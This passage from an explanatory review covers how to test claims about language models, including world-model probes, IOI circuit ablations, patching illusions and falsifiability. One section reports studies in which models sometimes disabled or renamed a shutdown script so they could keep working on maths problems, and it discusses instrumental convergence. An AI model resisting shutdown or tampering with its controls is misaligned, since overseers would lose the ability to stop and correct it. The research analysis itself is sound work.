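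They then tested whether the compression score measures what it is supposed to. In all 146 pairs of routes leading to the same place, including the 94 that failed the compression test, the model's activations gave the correct position after both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, while the activations still gave the correct position after both routes in 99.8% of cases. A low score can therefore mean either that the model failed to merge the two histories or that the rest of the journey was too hard.

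For the random-walk model, this is strong evidence against the claim that it has no coherent map. Strengthening the correct position after every turn also raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. That is still well short of 1, so either the correction was incomplete or something else goes wrong too. The two shortest-path models are a different matter. Only 13% and 17% of intersections reached 90% accuracy in them, and the original conclusion may well be right for both. (A probe in the 2024 study had seemed more favourable, identifying the position correctly 91% and 92% of the time. But it counted positions along rides, so a few busy intersections could dominate the result.)

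Part of the dispute is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues say that a model has recovered the map only if it accepts exactly the valid routes, and the random-walk model fails that requirement whatever its activations contain. A driver who needs directions will care about the routes, but a researcher repairing the model needs to know whether the fault is in its map or in how it tracks its position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi task with test trips that required planning no further ahead than in training, so that planning failures would be less likely to look like errors in the map.

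### Kepler or Newton

In astronomy, too, accurate predictions don't show how they were made. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's law, they trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet, using the same orbits. If the model already calculated forces, a few examples should have been enough.

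The force predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for a formula that would summarise the predicted strength of the force, and repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. Newton's law says that

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each sample, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct formula every time, so the test was possible to pass.

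These results count against the claim that the transformer uses Newton's law, but they don't show what it does instead. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame two design choices. One is that the original study turned coordinates into tokens by dividing each axis into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting vectors, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. A linear probe of the published model recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a model that represents positions poorly will have trouble calculating a force that depends on distance.

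The other choice is how much history to give the model. Liu and colleagues varied the number of past positions, training new models on unbinned coordinates with some noise added to the inputs for stability.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that the long history leads to a Keplerian model and the short one to a Newtonian model. The Keplerian models also had lower prediction errors, so anyone who chose by accuracy would pick a model that does not calculate forces.

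The evidence for a Newtonian model is weaker than 0.999 suggests. For a short time step Δt, physics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

When a model predicts a planet's next position from its last two, the acceleration (force per unit of mass) is nearly a weighted sum of those two positions and the correct next one. A linear probe might therefore find the acceleration in any accurate model of this kind, however the model computes its prediction. A better test would be to give the planet a sudden push halfway through a history of 100 positions. A model that calculates forces from the latest positions should predict accurately again almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to the whole history should go wrong, because the points now come from two ellipses.

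Vafa and colleagues suggest that models often learn only enough to know which moves are legal. When they trained a network for the board game Othello to output the board, the board was often wrong but allowed the right set of moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model also grouped intersections by legal turns, with 91% of intersections having a representation closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. But the model could also tell the individual intersections apart, so grouping by legal moves doesn't show whether a model has a world model.

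### Models that avoid being shut down

Claims about a model's motives are harder to test than claims about its maps, which can be compared with a street plan. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some language models sabotage a mechanism for switching them off. The models worked through a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a computer command. Partway through, they were told that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance by disabling the script.

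A desire to survive would explain this behaviour, but so would a drive to finish the maths problems, or confusion about which of the model's two instructions has priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to distinguish between these explanations in a similar environment, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
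|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the last three conditions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

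Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including saving results or submitting answers early. Palisade Research counted only successful sabotage. The 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the script in the other 93% of runs. Even with the instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini sometimes tried to rename the script or remove its permission to run. Its written reasoning included statements that it needed to complete the task or save its progress.

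The last condition is the most informative. If the model resists shutdown because it values staying on, it should still resist after the task is finished, but if it resists in order to finish the task, it no longer has a reason to. All three models complied, which favours the task explanation. The result also rules out frequent resistance in this condition, because 1,000 runs without resistance would be unlikely (about 5%) if the true rate were 0.3%.

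The warning about being wiped and replaced provides weaker evidence. Google DeepMind added it only to the instructions that had already produced 100% compliance, where a weak preference for survival could easily go undetected. Adding it to the instructions that produced 84% would have been a more sensitive test. The models may also have disbelieved the warning. In 89% of the non-compliant runs with the instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The prompt that raised compliance from 84% to 100% also made two changes at once, giving shutdown priority and telling the model to keep requesting problems. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped without making a request, apparently to accept the shutdown.

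### The response and the evidence since

Palisade Research had also tried clearer instructions, and published its results while the Google DeepMind team was preparing its post. In the strongest version, Palisade told the models that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the script. Google DeepMind tried these prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the ones it had written. It took the difference as more evidence that models are sensitive to wording.

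That is true, but the sentence about priority is hard to call ambiguous. The failures under that prompt count against the claim that unclear priorities explain all of the resistance. They don't favour self-preservation over a drive to finish the task as the explanation, because either could lead a model to ignore a clear instruction. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation could exist, and argues only that this environment is too noisy to measure one.

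The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism, but rates differed greatly between models. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the general instructions that come before the user's message) than when it was in the user's message. This result has no obvious explanation if models have a fixed drive to survive, or if they simply follow whichever instruction has the higher authority.

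*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might be evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist it when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The trials support the first claim, but supporting the second would require evidence about how the behaviour changes with more capable models and higher stakes.

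### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute see a wider problem in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They recommend that researchers studying scheming avoid the same mistakes.

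A famous anecdote from the ape studies shows the difficulty of explaining behavior. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have named the water and then the bird. Showing her a swan on dry land could have helped separate these explanations, because she should still sign "water" if it was part of her name for the swan.

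Some parts of the criticism apply to the shutdown studies more than others. Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials, so its evidence isn't anecdotal, and it varied the instructions instead of only describing what the models did. Attributing human traits to the models is a more serious risk, because "resistance" can refer to an action (the shutdown script didn't run) or a motive (the model wanted to survive), and the trials measure only the action.

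The criticised researchers do not seem to have replied directly, but the shutdown studies draw on an older theoretical argument called instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different goals will take some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, because those steps are useful for almost any goal. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the experiment shows this. The model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it finishing the task, and a clear instruction can outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that a narrow version of the argument, in which the model protects its current task, is enough to explain the results, without assuming that training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. The commenter answered that the narrow version was already the worry, since a more capable model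 would notice that the same reasoning applies to many more tasks.

The two therefore largely agree about why the model acted as it did, but disagree about what its behavior implies for future models. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, but the theory suggests how to distinguish protecting the task from protecting the model. The test needs cases in which shutdown affects only the task or only the model.

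| What happens if the model complies | Prediction if it protects the task | Prediction if it protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops and the task remains unfinished | Resists | Resists |
| The model stops and another model finishes the task | Complies | Resists |
| The model keeps running but loses the task | Resists | Complies |
| The model stops after finishing the task | Complies | Resists |

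The first row describes the original experiment, where the predictions agree, and the last describes the condition after the task, where compliance was 100%. The two middle rows would test the explanations while the task is unfinished. These tests need instructions that models sometimes disobey, such as the ones that produced 84% compliance, because otherwise a model may comply in every row whatever its motive.

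## When a case contradicts the claim

A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but not what. The claim may be false, the researcher may have applied it to inputs it doesn't cover, or the instrument (the ablation, the patch or the score) may be misleading. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with the assumptions needed to derive the prediction. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions and O is the predicted observation, then

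(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O

If O doesn't occur, at least one statement on the left is false, and logic alone can't tell which.

When a prediction fails, the error may be in the theory or in another assumption behind the prediction, and astronomy has examples of both. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that all the planets were known. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the place he had calculated. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, but nobody ever found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

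How much a failure should count against the claim depends on how reliable the assumptions were beforehand. Suppose a researcher thinks a claim has a 70% chance of being true and the instrument, independently, has a 95% chance of working. Suppose also that the prediction always succeeds if both are sound and is equally likely to fail in every other case. After a failure, the claim's probability is

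(0.70 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.10

If the instrument had a 60% chance of working, the same failure would lower the claim's probability only to 0.48. Researchers therefore need evidence about the instrument that doesn't depend on the claim.

| Possible fault | What to do | Result that points to this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Keep the prompts, but use a different ablation or none | The contradiction disappears |
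| Scope | Keep the instrument, but change one feature of the prompts at a time | The claim holds on the inputs it covers and fails on others |
| Claim | Do both | The contradiction remains on inputs the claim covers, whatever the instrument |

### Prompts in which both names repeat

The IOI algorithm removes every repeated name, so it should fail when both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on GPT-2 small with two new kinds of prompt:

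- **DoubleIO** mentions Mary a second time before "John gave a drink to", for example by adding "Mary was happy".
- **TripleIO** mentions her a third time, for example by also adding "Mary sat on a bench".

Wang and colleagues had run the full model on similar prompts and seen its performance drop, but they hadn't run the circuit on them. Nainani and colleagues ran both the model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. They define faithfulness as the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1.

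| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

According to Nainani and colleagues, the full model still favoured the right name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO prompts. This figure is a conversion of the average logit difference, not a count of prompts:

e^2.118 / (1 + e^2.118) = 0.89

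The average logit difference doesn't measure how often the model favours the right name. If the difference were 4.3 on half of the prompts and −0.1 on the rest, the average would be 2.1, but the model would favour the right name only half the time.

The average is still far from what the algorithm predicts. If the model removed both names, it should have little or no preference between them on DoubleIO prompts. If it suppressed the most frequent name most strongly, it should prefer "John" on TripleIO prompts. These scores come from the full model with nothing ablated, so a faulty ablation can't explain them.

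The rival rule, that the model only suppresses the giver's name, also fails. Under that rule, the extra mentions of Mary should make no difference, but the model lost 39% of its preference on DoubleIO prompts and 65% on TripleIO prompts. Some of the loss may come from the added text rather than the added names. Replacing "Mary was happy" with "everyone was happy" would show how much.

### Why the circuit did better than the model

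The circuit's score on the new prompts also contradicts the claim, for a different reason. The circuit was supposed to run the algorithm, yet it chose the right name almost every time on prompts where the algorithm has no answer. Despite this accuracy, the circuit fails as a description of GPT-2 small, because the full model is much less confident in the right name.

Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the mean ablation of every path outside the circuit. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the heads that detect repeated names. This omits nothing important on an original IOI prompt, where no other name repeats. On a DoubleIO prompt, the ablation cuts the paths from the second "Mary", so the circuit detects only the repetition of "John". The S-Inhibition Heads then suppress "John", and the Name Mover Heads output "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this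 "S2 hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject.

The attention patterns support this explanation. Nainani and colleagues divided each head's attention to the token that leads to the right answer by its attention to the token that leads to the wrong one. For S-Inhibition Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), this ratio was close to 1 in the full model but more than 2 in the circuit. One Duplicate Token Head and two Induction Heads showed the same pattern. Two other S-Inhibition Heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favoured the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to get the answer right.

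The ablation treated paths outside the circuit as unimportant, as the circuit diagram implies. That was nearly true on the original prompts but false on the new ones, so the problem lies in the claim about connections as well as in the instrument. The claim has a narrower scope than its users might assume.

### What fell and what survived

To learn how the model handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the missing paths. Restoring paths from the second "Mary" made the circuit match the model most closely. This added ten connections, two for each of the three Duplicate Token Heads and the two Previous Token Heads. Restoring paths from the first "Mary" made little difference, and restoring paths from other words made the match worse. For TripleIO, they added another ten connections for the third "Mary".

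| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Share of connections from the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 0.765 | 0.778 |

(For TripleIO, dividing the two logit differences gives 0.79, which is also the figure in the paper's text.)

The stated algorithm was therefore refuted as a general account of how the model chooses between two names, but the claim about which heads perform the task was not. The overlap figures slightly overstate the evidence, because a search that starts from the old circuit and only adds connections will always keep all of the old ones. In a separate, more convincing search, Nainani and colleagues used the new prompts to measure the effect of every head in the model and found no new Name Mover Heads. The heads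 that most influenced the Name Mover Heads were again the known S-Inhibition Heads.

### A patch that uses a dormant route

The ablation in the IOI study removed a signal that the model uses. A patch can instead create a signal that the model doesn't normally use, which makes a false claim appear to pass the test.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden values are (x, 0, x). The network adds twice the second value to the third, so the output equals x. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while the second is connected but dormant, because its value is always 0.

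Now run the network on 1 and patch in the activations for 5, but only along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output is the same as if the input had been 5. An experimenter might conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, although in normal runs the third unit does that.

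Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They trained two directions that were supposed to carry the position of the names in the first clause. One was in the residual stream after layer 8, and the other was inside that layer's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the task. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. The researchers could therefore remove the disconnected part of each direction and patch again.

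| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching all the MLP's hidden values also patches the trained direction, yet doing so slightly strengthened the right answer. So the trained direction has its effect only if the rest of the layer keeps its old values. The direction in the residual stream doesn't have this problem.

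### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, these effects are facts about representations spread over many units, and a good method should find them. They also argue that removing the disconnected part as a test can reject a sound direction. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the input. Patching it changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the disconnected part removed gives only 1.8.

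This counterexample depends on a detail. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and Wu and colleagues patched along the shorter vector without rescaling it to length 1. With rescaling, which they say the original code does, the output is 5 again. They expected rescaling to make the effect of removing the disconnected part even larger, but the calculation shows the reverse:

(1, 0, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 2, 1) = (1, 1.6, 1.8), and 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5

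This doesn't make the test work in the toy network, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The network's single output depends on only one direction, so the test can't separate the two cases. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example. The test has much more information to use in an MLP layer with 768 outputs.

The reply's other objections are stronger. The patch in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can also fall a lot when the model's output probabilities hardly change. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. Makelov and colleagues answer in their paper that several components often share one signal, so a component matters if patching it reliably removes half of the difference, even if that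 doesn't flip the answer. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may just insert the other fact's answer.

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got nearly the same results. Patching the residual stream flipped about 70% of predictions, while patching the MLP flipped 4%. Both sides thus have evidence against the claim that the MLP direction normally carries the names' positions, but they disagree about whether the patch had ever seemed to support it. The dispute may also be narrower than the titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger, a coauthor of the reply, joined the original paper as a coauthor for its published version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

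### Activations outside their normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce activations that the network never has on its own. A dormant unit that becomes active is one example. For another, suppose the normal activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the disc. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the disc.

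In a small example by Grant and colleagues, a network has three units, any of which can make it classify an input as A. Class A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and class B inputs activate none of the three. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs, and the network then classifies both as A. It classifies one through the first unit, as it would a natural input. It classifies the other only through the third unit, which no natural input activates. The output is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which unit produced it. Whether the abnormal route matters depends on the claim and on what the later layers do.

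In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how well researchers could detect the abnormal cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after an intervention showed whether the intervention's success had depended on them.

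A patched activation's distance from natural activations was useless or misleading as a warning sign that an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", these successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Training also steered interventions toward the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on this task depended on those pathways. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the share was at most 7%.

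Liu and Chen propose a different check. After the intervention, they force each later MLP neuron back into the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. The check worked well for pathways that made single neurons unusually active, but it often failed when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unnatural.

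Liu and Chen then applied the check to the unmodified models. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their normal range. That is reassuring about unusually active neurons, since the check caught between 80% and 94% of such cases planted in their positive control. But it caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases with unusual combinations, so it could miss most of those in the unmodified models. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement failed the check under a restricted form of DAS that excluded the most likely directions. Liu and Chen treat these 49 cases as candidates for inspection, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

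### Self-repair

A true claim can also fail a test because the network compensates for the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. In the standard example, from the IOI study, Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads and backup heads took over. The prediction that performance would collapse assumed that the rest of the network would behave as before.

Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup adds 2.5 when the head is missing. Ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, which seems to refute the claim that the head is important. If the experimenter also freezes the backup at its value from the normal run, the logit difference falls by 3. The first result measures how much the model depends on the head, and the second measures how much the head normally contributes. Researchers should specify which of these they are claiming.

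Self-repair can also complicate the check for abnormal routes. When Liu and Chen force neurons back into range, later layers may react, so the resulting loss of preference is an imperfect measure of what the intervention had relied on.

A researcher could explain away any failed ablation by saying "there must be a backup", so anyone who says this has to find the backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests methods for finding backups on the IOI circuit, where eight backups are already documented. It supplies the circuit's main heads and scores each method on how well it recovers those eight. It also compares the scores with a separate measurement of repair based on freezing. Once a researcher names the heads responsible for self-repair, the claim can be refuted, for instance if freezing those heads leaves the effect of the ablation unchanged.

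### When a repair is an improvement

Researchers can almost always adjust a claim to fit a failed test. To count as progress, the new version should meet two conditions:

1. It rules out some result that the old version allowed.
2. It passes a test on cases that did not suggest the repair.

Le Verrier's explanation of Uranus's orbit made a testable prediction, the position of an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune there. His explanation of Mercury's orbit also predicted an unseen planet, but astronomers never found it.

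The easiest way to repair the IOI algorithm is to restrict it to prompts in which only one name repeats. This is honest, but it adds no new predictions that could be refuted.

The repaired circuit is better. It implies that cutting the paths from the second "Mary" should strengthen the model's preference for "Mary", whereas the old circuit implied that those paths don't matter. The fit improved much more on TripleIO, where the gap between circuit and model shrank from 1.95 to 0.25, than on DoubleIO, where it shrank only from 0.60 to 0.50 because the repaired circuit is now too low by nearly as much as the old one was too high.

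The second condition is harder to meet, because Nainani and colleagues scored each repaired circuit on the kind of prompt they had used to find it. On TripleIO, as on DoubleIO, they compared several sets of paths, and the best set was the one that the DoubleIO repair suggests. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. For a fresh test, they could have predicted from the DoubleIO repair that a third "Mary" would need ten more connections of the same kind, added these, and scored the result once on TripleIO.

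*Certified Circuits* (2026) finds circuits on one set of prompts and scores them on held-out prompts. Some held-out prompts have the original form, and others contain distractions, such as an extra object or place in IOI prompts. Suitable new prompts for testing the repaired circuit might mention Mary four times or use three names.

These results do not identify a new algorithm. One candidate is that each extra mention of Mary lowers the logit difference by a fixed amount. The fall from 3.484 to 2.118 sets that amount at 1.366, so the prediction for TripleIO is 0.75. The actual value was 1.227, which counts against this candidate. A second candidate is that each extra mention has 65% of the effect of the one before. This fits all three averages, but it has three adjustable numbers, so it would fit almost any three averages. It predicts about 0.65 for prompts with four mentions of Mary, so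 testing those prompts could refute it.

DoubleIO prompts also don't show why the model prefers "Mary". The giver's name is always the last name before the blank, so the model might be suppressing either the giver or the most recent name. The pair of prompts about John liking Mary and Mary liking John could help distinguish these explanations, because the giver in them is not the most recent name.

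The order of the names also matters. Both the model and the repaired circuit did better on DoubleIO prompts when Mary came first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports this with another method, tracing a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. In GPT-2, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the giver and the receiver, while in Pythia they depended more on the wording. A repair that works for GPT-2 may therefore not work for Pythia.

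Nainani and colleagues suggest that Head 2.2, a Previous Token Head, determines which repeated name the model suppresses, because it attends mostly to whichever name comes first. But this doesn't explain the direction of the effect. If Mary comes first, extra attention to her name should strengthen the signal that she is repeated and make the model suppress "Mary" more. Instead, the model does better. A direct test would force Head 2.2 to attend equally to both names on new DoubleIO prompts. If the head is responsible for the order effect, the difference between the two orders should shrink. If the difference stays the same, this explanation is wrong too.

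## Telling a well-supported theory from one that nothing could refute

A theory can fit all the evidence because it is true, or because it would have fitted any result. For example, the rule that each extra mention of Mary has 65% of the effect of the one before had enough adjustable numbers to fit almost any averages. This problem is harder to notice in a broad theory, or in a method that searches through thousands of explanations.

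### What a good fit is worth

The philosopher Karl Popper compared Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a particular angle, and astronomers who measured the angle during a 1919 eclipse could have found a different one. Adler's theory explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since the theory could explain either act, neither was evidence for it. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it.

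This criterion is all-or-nothing, so a theory that forbids one bizarre outcome meets it just as well as one that forbids nearly everything. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who developed the idea of severe tests, treats support as a matter of degree, so a claim gains more support from passing a more severe test.

The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler applied similar reasoning to psychology in their 2000 paper "How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?". Psychologists often supported a theory by showing that a model with adjustable parameters fitted their data. Roberts and Pashler objected that readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, whether any of those results was plausible, and how precise the data are.

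Suppose one theory predicts that a model's accuracy after an ablation will be between 40% and 45%, and another predicts only that it will be at most 95%. A researcher measures 43%, which fits both. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely when a theory is false, the first theory had a 5% chance of fitting even if it was false, and the second had a 95% chance. The measurement is therefore much stronger evidence for the first theory.

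| | Theory allowing 5% of outcomes | Theory allowing 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fit if the theory is true | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a fit if it is false | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.05 |
| Probability after the fit, starting from 50% | 95% | 51% |
| Independent fits needed for a ratio of 20 | 1 | 59 |

The share of the scale that a theory allows is only a rough guide, because some outcomes are much more plausible than others. If the task has two possible answers, an ablation that ruins the model will reduce its accuracy to about chance, or 50%. A theory that predicts an accuracy between 48% and 53% also allows only 5% of the scale, but if 80% of damaging ablations lead to an accuracy in that range, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Imprecise data weaken the test too. A measurement of 43% with a margin of 20 points either way would also agree with a theory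 that predicts 60% to 65%.

The calculation assumes that the researcher chose the theory before seeing the result. If 20 theories each allow a different 5% of the scale and together cover all of it, one of them is certain to fit. A researcher who reports only the theory that fits can truthfully say that it ruled out 95% of the outcomes, even though the procedure could not have failed. Judging how severe a test was therefore requires counting everything the researcher, or the researcher's software, was free to choose.

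### Many explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its unknown quantities always lead to different distributions of data. Writing θ for the unknown quantities, Méloux and colleagues give the condition in their paper on dead salmons as

θ₁ ≠ θ₂ implies P(data | θ₁) ≠ P(data | θ₂)

When this condition fails, collecting more data of the same kind can't settle which value is right. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Explanations that no available test can tell apart form what they call an equivalence class, and a new kind of test can split the class.

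In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how large such classes can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed every explanation that passed the field's usual tests. More than one algorithm computes XOR correctly. The first two columns of intermediate steps below belong to one algorithm, "a or b, but not both", and the next two to another, "a without b, or b without a".

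| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to read each neuron in those subnetworks as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "true" and AND if the cutoff is 1.5, and both readings fit every activation.

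The algorithm-first search started from a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. A mapping from steps to neurons passed only if interchange interventions on those neurons always had the effect the algorithm predicted.

| Search | What passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each (45,543 in total) |
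| Algorithm first, with two candidate algorithms | 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm |

Some of the 45,543 readings describe the same algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and two circuits can differ by a single unimportant connection. A subnetwork that can compute XOR on its own may also play little part in the full network. The 159 mappings are more worrying because they passed a causal test, and two different algorithms passed it on the same network.

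When the researchers repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing, and the circuit-first search skipped the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

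XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so it offers very few cases on which explanations could disagree. The number of valid explanations fell when the networks had a more demanding task, computing several logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run the same count on a language model, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

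Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which refer to different quantities but predict the same results. If an explanation is only a tool for predicting or controlling a network, several can be equally good.

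In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. They argue that there is a single ideal explanation to aim for. Their stricter standard would exclude many circuits that merely reproduce the output, but it wouldn't decide between OR and AND for the neuron with values 0, 1 and 2, because both readings match its activations. To decide, a researcher has to find out how later neurons respond to the difference between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2.

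### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

The algorithm-first search belongs to an approach called causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions. The algorithm's variables rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers first transform the activations into new coordinates with an invertible function φ, the alignment map. An interchange intervention then has four steps:

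1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations h_base and h_source.
2. Calculate φ(h_base) and φ(h_source).
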